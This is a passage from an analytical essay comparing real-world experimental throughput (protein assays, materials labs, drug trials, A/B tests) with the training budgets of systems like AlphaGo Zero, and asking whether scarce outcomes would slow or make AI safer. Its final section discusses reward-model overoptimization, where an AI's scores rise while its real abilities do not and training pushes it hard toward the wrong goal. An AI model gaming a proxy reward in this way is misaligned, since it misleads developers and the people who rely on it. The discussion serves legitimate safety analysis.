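4. They used magnetic beads to pull out proteins by the end opposite the DNA. Only uncut proteins still brought their DNA with them.
5. They sequenced that DNA and counted how often each protein appeared.

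Proteins that survive higher concentrations of the enzyme are more stable, so counting the survivors gives each protein a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. Testing a library of up to 900,000 proteins took a week and about $2,000 of reagents, or about a fifth of a cent per protein for a full library. That price excludes making and sequencing the DNA, which could cost much more.

Repeat experiments on a pool of about 807,000 sequences gave consistent results, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 for the 84% that passed quality checks. The results also agreed reasonably well with conventional tests of 1,188 variants, with correlations above 0.75 for all ten proteins compared. But Tsuboyama and colleagues kept only about 776,000 of their 1.8 million measurements in their high-quality set.

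Testing at this scale requires knowing which candidate produced which result. An ordinary instrument would measure only the average of the 900,000 proteins in the tube. The assay works because the property being tested determines which DNA survives, and sequencing can count DNA from a mixture. Experiments on living cells use the same principle when a useful variant helps its cell grow.

When the property doesn't affect survival, researchers can sometimes make each cell's brightness depend on how well its variant works. A machine then sorts the cells into groups by brightness, and sequencing shows which variants ended up in each group. According to *sortscore*, a paper on software for analysing these experiments, sorting handles millions of cells but only thousands of variants. Sorting also reduces a continuous measurement to a few categories, which adds noise, and it remains slow and expensive.

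These experiments measure many more cells than variants because results vary from cell to cell. Xu, Aslanzadeh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Massively parallel functional genomic assays in endocrinology* that a protein 1,000 amino acids long has about 20,000 variants with one amino acid changed. Measuring each variant in enough cells to reduce the noise can take millions of cells. Counting each cell as an evaluation would greatly overstate how many variants the experiment tested.

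Pooled experiments can also use microscopes to measure properties such as a cell's shape. *Image-based, pooled phenotyping reveals multidimensional, disease-specific variant effects* describes a method that photographs cells and then reads a genetic barcode inside each one. The study covered about 3,000 variants of two genes, a tiny fraction of the number in the protein-stability assay, but recorded many features of each cell.

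Many useful tests can't be pooled. OpenAI and Ginkgo's candidates were recipes for a liquid, so combining them in one tube would have produced a single new mixture. The A-Lab's powders have no barcodes to identify them once mixed, and if a patient took many experimental drugs at once, researchers couldn't tell which one worked.

Pooling also increases the number of evaluations but not the number of rounds. Tsuboyama and colleagues collected their data with four large libraries, and used results from earlier ones to redesign a few proteins in later ones. A training loop built on this assay could get nearly a million results for each update, but at one library a week it could update at most 52 times a year.

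### Drug trials, chips and public policy

The capacity of slow tests is much harder to measure, and the figures here and in the next section are rough orders of magnitude, not published counts. Researchers register tens of thousands of clinical studies a year worldwide. That total is a poor estimate of the capacity available to any one training loop, because most of these studies test unrelated treatments on different diseases.

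A late-stage drug trial usually takes two to five years from planning to results and costs about ten million to several hundred million dollars. It needs about 770 patients to compare a 60% recovery rate with a 50% one, according to the sample-size formula in the theory section. Together, those patients provide one result about one drug. A developer running trials one after another could complete only two to five in ten years.

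Developers can get faster feedback from blood tests, scans or animal experiments, which serve as surrogates for patients' eventual health. They can also check results partway through a trial and drop a dose that is working poorly. These methods allow more rounds of testing, but a drug that improves blood test results may not help patients live longer.

Making a modern chip takes roughly two to four months, because each wafer passes through hundreds of steps. Wafers commonly travel in lots of 25, and engineers can give each wafer slightly different settings, so one round can test many variations of the process. Changing the chip's design is more expensive because it requires new masks (the stencils used to print the circuit). A full set for an advanced chip can cost millions of dollars. Engineers can speed up some experiments by running only part of the process. They also have good simulators,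 so they need far fewer physical tests.

Trials of business practices and public policies often take a length of time that researchers can't shorten. For example, testing how a teaching method affects exam results usually takes a school year. The number of schools or towns willing to take part limits how many versions researchers can compare. Pupils in the same school also tend to have similar results, so adding pupils at the same schools reduces noise less than adding schools. Economic conditions may change before the next round, making the old results less useful for training.

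### Online A/B tests

An A/B test shows two versions of a website or app to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. The largest internet companies each run more than 10,000 a year. Between a tenth and a third of these tests find an improvement, depending on the company and product.

Cursor's training used each user response as a separate evaluation, but an A/B test combines many responses to evaluate one change to the product. If 5% of visitors buy something, detecting a rise to 5.1% takes about 750,000 visitors for each version, or about 1.5 million responses for one evaluation.

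Companies can run hundreds of tests at once because they can assign each user separately to every test. A company that ran 10,000 two-week tests a year would have about 380 running at any time. A test normally has to last at least a week because people behave differently at weekends. A team working on one feature could complete about 26 two-week rounds in a year, even if the company ran thousands of tests.

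False positives are also a problem. If 10% of 1,000 changes help, and the tests detect 80% of those but also pass 2.5% of the changes that don't help, about 22 of the 102 apparent improvements are false. Finding the false ones would take another round of tests on all 102.

### The fields side by side

Italics mark weakly supported figures. Those in the first three rows are calculated from published settings and may not match sustained practice. Those in the last four are rough estimates not based on any published count.

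| Field | Evaluations per round | Time per round | Rounds per year | Cost per evaluation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | up to 32 recipes | *about 1 day* | *up to 365* | not reported | 4 of 40 reported successes inconclusive |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | 1,656 to 7,809 mixtures | 3 to 4 weeks | *12 to 18* | *about 10 cents, ingredients only* | 17% typical variation between repeats |
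| Pooled protein stability | up to 900,000 proteins | 1 week | *up to 52* | 0.2 cents, reagents only | correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 between repeats, after quality checks |
| Late-stage drug trials | *1 trial per drug* | *2 to 5 years* | *0.2 to 0.5* | *$10 million to several hundred million* | *hundreds or thousands of patients per verdict* |
| Chip fabrication | *25 wafers* | *2 to 4 months* | *3 to 6* | *thousands of dollars per wafer, plus masks* | *small differences between wafers* |
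| Policy trials | *1 to 5 versions* | *1 to 3 years* | *0.3 to 1* | *$100,000 to several million* | *high, with few independent sites* |
| A/B tests at one large company | *about 380 tests* | *2 weeks* | *26* | *mostly staff time and lost sales* | *often over a million users per verdict* |

Of the three laboratory systems, the A-Lab has the most rounds but the fewest tests per round. The pooled assay has nearly 30,000 times as many tests per round as the A-Lab, but far fewer rounds. The A/B row covers a whole company, so most of its 380 tests concern different features and would contribute little to a generator trained on one feature.

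## The historical budgets measured against real-world capacity

At its fastest reported pace, the A-Lab would take about 650 years to test as many recipes as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. A pooled protein assay could supply as many results in six weeks, but only in six batches, so a generator would have few chances to learn from one batch before proposing the next. A search-and-distill system in these fields may need far fewer results than AlphaGo Zero did if it starts from a capable model, or more because of noise and changing conditions, so neither figure is a forecast of how long it would take.

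### Budgets and capacities

The first table collects budgets from the earlier sections, with estimates in italics.

| System | Outcome evaluations | Distinct problems | Search simulations | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | 4.9 million | 1 | *1.6 trillion* | *196* |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 1 | *3.2 trillion* | continuous |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | 140 million | 1 | *22 trillion* | continuous |
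| KataGo | 4.2 million | 1, on several board sizes | *0.4 trillion* | not reported |
| AlphaTensor | *17 million* | up to 125 | *0.64 trillion* | not reported |
| AlphaProof, main training | *70 to 400 million* | 1 million problems, 80 million statements | *17 to 100 billion* | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | *80,000 to 208,000* | 0 | 650 |
| ScaleRL, 8B model | *15.2 million* | 52,000 | 0 | *at least 925* |
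| Thinking Machines' mathematics run | 320,000 | 10,000 | 0 | not reported |
| TTT-Discover | 25,600 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Physical Intelligence's robots, per task | 600 to 1,920 | 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 |

AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games are a convenient reference point because several later runs, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, were a similar size. TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts illustrate what a system might use if it starts from a capable model. The second table shows how long each field would take to supply those totals. Its last column shows how long 196 rounds would take if the field could run any number of tests at once.

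| Field | Evaluations per year | Time for 25,600 | Time for 4.9 million | Time for 196 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 146 billion requests | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 12 to 16 days |
| Pooled protein stability | 47 million | 1 week | 6 weeks | 3.8 years |
| QT-Opt's seven grasping robots | 1.7 million | 5 days | 2.8 years | not reported |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | 56,000 | 5.5 months | 87 years | 11 to 16 years |
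| A/B tests at one large company | 10,000 | 2.6 years | 490 years | 7.5 years |
| A-Lab | 1,600 to 7,600 | 3.4 to 16 years | 650 to 3,000 years | 6.5 months |
| Chip fabrication, one lot at a time | 75 to 150 wafers | 170 to 340 years | 33,000 to 65,000 years | 33 to 65 years |
| Policy trials, one at a time | 0.3 to 5 versions | 5,000 to 85,000 years | 1 to 16 million years | 200 to 590 years |
| Late-stage drug trials, one at a time | 0.2 to 0.5 | 51,000 to 130,000 years | 10 to 25 million years | 390 to 980 years |

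The last three rows describe a single programme, and many programmes can run at once. But even at 30,000 clinical studies a year worldwide, reaching 4.9 million would take about 160 years, and most of the results would concern unrelated treatments.

### A materials laboratory and AlphaGo Zero

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or 20.8 a day, so matching AlphaGo Zero would take

4.9 million ÷ 20.8 ≈ 236,000 days ≈ 650 years.

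Filling all 32 furnace places every day would shorten this to 420 years. It would take 3,000 years at the pace the laboratory kept up over a year and a half.

Time per round is a much smaller problem, because a furnace batch takes about a day. With 780 copies of the A-Lab, each testing 32 recipes a day, researchers could run about as many tests daily as the 25,000 games in one AlphaGo Zero batch, and match all 196 batches in about six and a half months. Investors have started to pay for more laboratory equipment. Meyer reports in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that the company Periodic raised $300 million in September 2025 to build physical laboratories. He gives the A-Lab's output as 58 targets in 17 days, but the lab ran six times as many tests.

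The laboratories would also need enough different materials to make. AlphaGo Zero played the same game, Go, 4.9 million times, but the A-Lab tried an average of about six recipes for each material it set out to make. At that rate, 4.9 million tests would require nearly 800,000 target materials.

### A protein assay and AlphaGo Zero

Each library in the pooled assay holds up to 900,000 proteins, so 4.9 million measurements would take six libraries, six weeks and about $12,000 of reagents, not counting the DNA. Tsuboyama and colleagues kept only 43% of their measurements in their high-quality set. At that rate, 4.9 million measurements of that quality would take 13 weeks.

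The assay compares better when information is measured in bits. A correlation of 0.97 between repeats implies that the variance from real differences between proteins is about 32 times the variance from measurement error. By the formula in the theory section, each measurement can convey about 2.5 bits, whereas a game result conveys at most one. Two or three libraries could therefore match the maximum information in 4.9 million game results. The libraries' total is an upper limit, because similar proteins tend to have similar stability, which would make many of the results predictable.

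The assay can test enough designs per round, but its rounds are slow. At one batch a week, 196 batches would take 3.8 years, though each batch of 25,000 would fill less than 3% of a library. If ordering new DNA added three weeks to each round, the run would take 15 years. Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds, but only up to a point. By the end, the generator would have learned to design small, stable proteins, which may not bind to anything useful.

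### A/B tests and a small RLVR run

Thinking Machines' mathematics run made 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems. A company that runs 10,000 A/B tests a year would need

320,000 ÷ 10,000 = 32 years

to supply as many verdicts. Chen and colleagues' training on a single polygon problem used 25,600 rollouts, which would take 2.6 years. A full year of tests would fill fewer than three of the thousand steps in Sheng and colleagues' run.

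GRPO would also require testing in groups of, say, 16 versions of each feature, which allows 625 groups a year. At 750,000 visitors per version, each group and its shared comparison version would need 12.75 million visitors. If one change in ten helps, 19% of these groups would contain no improvement.

If each response counted separately, as it does in Cursor's training, 10,000 tests with 1.5 million visitors each would supply 15 billion evaluations. But a single response provides almost no information about a change that affects one visitor in a thousand.

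### Reasons the yardstick may be too high

Few developers with expensive tests would start from random moves, as AlphaGo Zero did, if they could start from human demonstrations, as Physical Intelligence did. Starting from demonstrations would save more tests than better training methods alone. KataGo became superhuman after 1 to 2.5 million games, many on small boards. The A-Lab would still need 130 to 330 years at its faster pace to run that many tests.

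Surrogates can get more use out of each real result, as QT-Opt's network did. Suppose a pretrained generator cut a materials project to 25,600 tests, and a surrogate then ruled out nine in ten. The A-Lab could run the remaining 2,560 in four months at its faster pace, or 19 months at its slower one. Both reductions are assumptions, and no one has demonstrated them together in materials science.

Better reasoning might reduce the number further. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, suggests that an AI might find the answer in existing data, replace one slow test with many quick ones, or build a device that works whichever hypothesis is true. It compares software engineers, who test constantly because testing is cheap, with designers of space probes, who think much harder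 before each launch. Each test was also cheap for AlphaGo Zero's developers, so they had little reason to use fewer.

Its main historical example, the Human Genome Project, is less impressive because it finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15. The project did most of the mapping in its last two years using new methods, but it took eleven years to reach that point.

### Reasons it may be too low

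Every game of Go gave an exact result under fixed rules, whereas each cell-free mixture took four reactions to measure. Some real-world tests can't be repeated at all. A company can launch a product only once into a market that has never seen it, so it can't find out whether the result was luck.

Changing conditions can limit how much useful data accumulates. If A/B test results stay relevant for two years, a company running 10,000 tests a year never has more than 20,000 current results, so it would never reach 25,600. Real data loses its value gradually, so the limit would be less sharp, but in a slow field old results can still go out of date as fast as new ones arrive.

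AlphaZero also had plenty to practise on through self-play, as did AlphaProof through machine-made statements. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that most economically important work has no such source of practice. Customers reveal whether they want a product only when someone offers it to them, and a simulation can't include preferences that nobody knows yet. The argument is stronger for new products than for physical systems, whose behaviour researchers can sometimes calculate.

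### Effective horizon length

Forecasters were using a similar argument before reasoning models existed. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train an AI that would transform the economy:

training computation = F × H × KPᵅ

*F* is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the experience a person would have in one second. The model has *P* parameters and needs *KPᵅ* "effective horizons" of experience, where *K* and *α* are constants. Each horizon lasts *H* subjective seconds.

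AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of *H* as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change makes the model better or worse. Rare rewards, delayed consequences and chance all increase *H*, so it combines most of the difficulties of real-world testing in one number.

Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and her median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations depending on its value. For a much smaller model that could learn new video games as quickly as a person, she assumed 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and a one-hour horizon:

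3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

(Her printed formula has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but her answer matches the calculation above.) The last two factors come to 65 billion horizons, so the model would need about 7 million years of play. A computer can run games much faster than a person plays them, but nobody can speed up a furnace or a clinical trial in the same way. Cotra noted that a model with horizons of several years would have to run faster than real time, with people involved in only a tiny share of its training.

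She also gave reasons why *H* might be shorter than it first appears. A reward model can stand in for long-term results, and expert iteration can break a long chain of reasoning into short steps. A task may also consist mostly of skills that give quick feedback. In her example, *N* parts of a task have a horizon of 1 step and *M* parts have a horizon of 10,000, which gives an average of

(N + 10,000M) ÷ (N + M).

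If there are a thousand short parts for each long one, the average is only 11 steps. A chemist's work may have a similar structure, with many skills that a computer can check and a few that need a laboratory.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, concludes that Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, assumed that training would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates are nearer 200%. The review also judges her horizons by the length of tasks that AI systems can now complete, which is a different quantity. A model can complete an hour-long task after training on much shorter ones, so we can't infer from its success how much experience its training needed.

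AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses Cotra's idea to explain why AI systems have been weaker at long tasks. Developers can't give a model a billion companies to run the way they can give it a billion words to predict. But the length of software tasks that AI could complete still doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Either long tasks need fewer examples than the simplest version of the argument implies, or much of the skill learned on short tasks carries over to them.

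### The dispute over physical experiments

In 2025 and 2026 the argument turned to AI systems that do research themselves. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could make pure mathematics ten times faster, because perhaps 90% of the bottleneck is thinking and routine work. This follows from a standard formula. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by

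1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

With *f* at 0.9, even infinitely fast thinking speeds up the work by only a factor of 10. In a field where experiments take up 90% of the time and AI can't shorten them, the maximum speedup is a factor of 1.11.

cpwalker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, recounts a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. By the same formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to remove at least 90% of the time that biology now takes. Thinking alone is unlikely to account for that much, so AI would also have to make experiments faster, run more of them at once or make many unnecessary. The research systems that Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes save time mostly on reading, forming hypotheses and interpreting data.

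The formula assumes a fixed amount of experimental work, but more thinking might reduce it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines this possibility for experiments on computers, using an economic model that also applies to laboratories. With equal weights on thinking *L* and experiments *K*, the output of research is

(½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/ρ), with p = ρ.

A negative *ρ* means that neither input can fully replace the other. If the number of experiments stays fixed, unlimited thinking doubles the output when *ρ* is −1 but multiplies it by 32 when *ρ* is −0.2. Much of the disagreement is over the value of *ρ*, which probably differs between fields with good simulators and fields without them.

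More AI researchers wouldn't necessarily help either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research also depends on being able to divide work among many researchers and combine their results. The time needed for 196 rounds shows a similar limit in a training loop.

Sceptics often point to self-driving cars. In slides on AI adoption, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so innovation can go only as fast as adoption allows. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news report on both sides of the dispute, contrasts AlphaZero's hours of chess training with the decades that self-driving has taken. Developers can't let a car fail millions of times on public roads, because its mistakes can kill people. But self-driving also required building sensors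 and satisfying regulators, so the gap isn't due to scarce data alone.

The most detailed reply is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It accepts that current methods would need huge amounts of data to learn every job, but predicts that AI researchers working inside a data centre will invent methods that learn from as few examples as people do, or fewer. The paper argues that these methods should then work in the real world, because learning algorithms such as AlphaZero's carry over to new tasks much better than trained networks do.

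The example supports only half of that argument. AlphaZero's method carried over between Go, chess and shogi, but it still needed tens of millions of new outcomes for each game. The reply therefore depends on the more efficient methods, which Forethought considers likely but which don't exist yet. People show that learning this efficiently is possible, though they start with the results of a long evolutionary history.

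Forethought also estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That could teach a system to do what those people do, but the recordings wouldn't show what happens when someone tries an untested compound or policy. Automating existing work and discovering new facts require different data, and some of the disagreement comes from treating them as one question. The two sides are closer on discovery. According to Transformer, both mostly accept that experiments which must run one after another would still cause delays, and so does Amodei. For example, learning which drugs slow ageing might take 60 years.

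### Would scarce outcomes make AI safer?

AlphaZero tested its choices in tens of millions of games, but nobody can run tens of millions of companies, election campaigns or wars. An AI system that learned to run these only from real outcomes would have too few outcomes for training to optimize it as hard as AlphaZero. It might therefore never exceed people by as much as AlphaZero did at chess, and people would see many of its failures while it was learning.

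Reed comes close to this claim. He expects general superintelligence to require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy, and says this would be great news. He also suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI companies' internal use of AI for research. But AI research is one of the fields where feedback is easiest to get. Forethought points out that the companies can observe their own research directly and build tests for whatever their models do badly, although it accepts that a shortage of data could delay full automation.

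The safety claim also assumes that the system has to learn its skills from the outcomes. A pretrained generator may already have them, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement under random rewards suggests. If a model already produces a successful plan once in a hundred attempts, finding one takes about 100 tests, not millions. Repeated rounds could optimize much further. With the perfect distillation imagined in the theory section, ten rounds of 100 tests would be equivalent to picking the best of 10²⁰ attempts. Real training would fall far short of this, but a small number of outcomes doesn't by itself guarantee weak optimization.

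Long projects may also consist of skills that a model can practise separately. AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who had no earlier twenty-year projects to learn from but built Facebook over twenty years by programming, raising money and hiring people, one stage at a time.

Reed doubts that pretraining supplies such skills, because most text describes work without recording how someone did it. Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Reed makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work. That exception may cover some of the most dangerous abilities, since hacking is largely writing code and much persuasion is written.

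Surrogates weaken the claim in a different way, by standing in for most real-world tests. A developer can train a reward model on a few thousand real outcomes and then optimize against it millions of times. If the reward model is accurate, the scarcity of real outcomes no longer limits the system much, but if it's inaccurate, the result may be what Reed calls a Goodhart singularity, in which an AI's scores keep rising while its real abilities don't. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in experiments with reward models.

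Reed treats such failure mainly as a limit on capability, but it's also a safety problem. Training would still have optimized the system very hard for the wrong goal, and a system can do harm without being good at everything. Having few real-world results would also make the error harder to catch. If a system fails badly in 1% of cases and its developer can run only 100 real tests, the developer has a 37% chance of seeing no bad failures.
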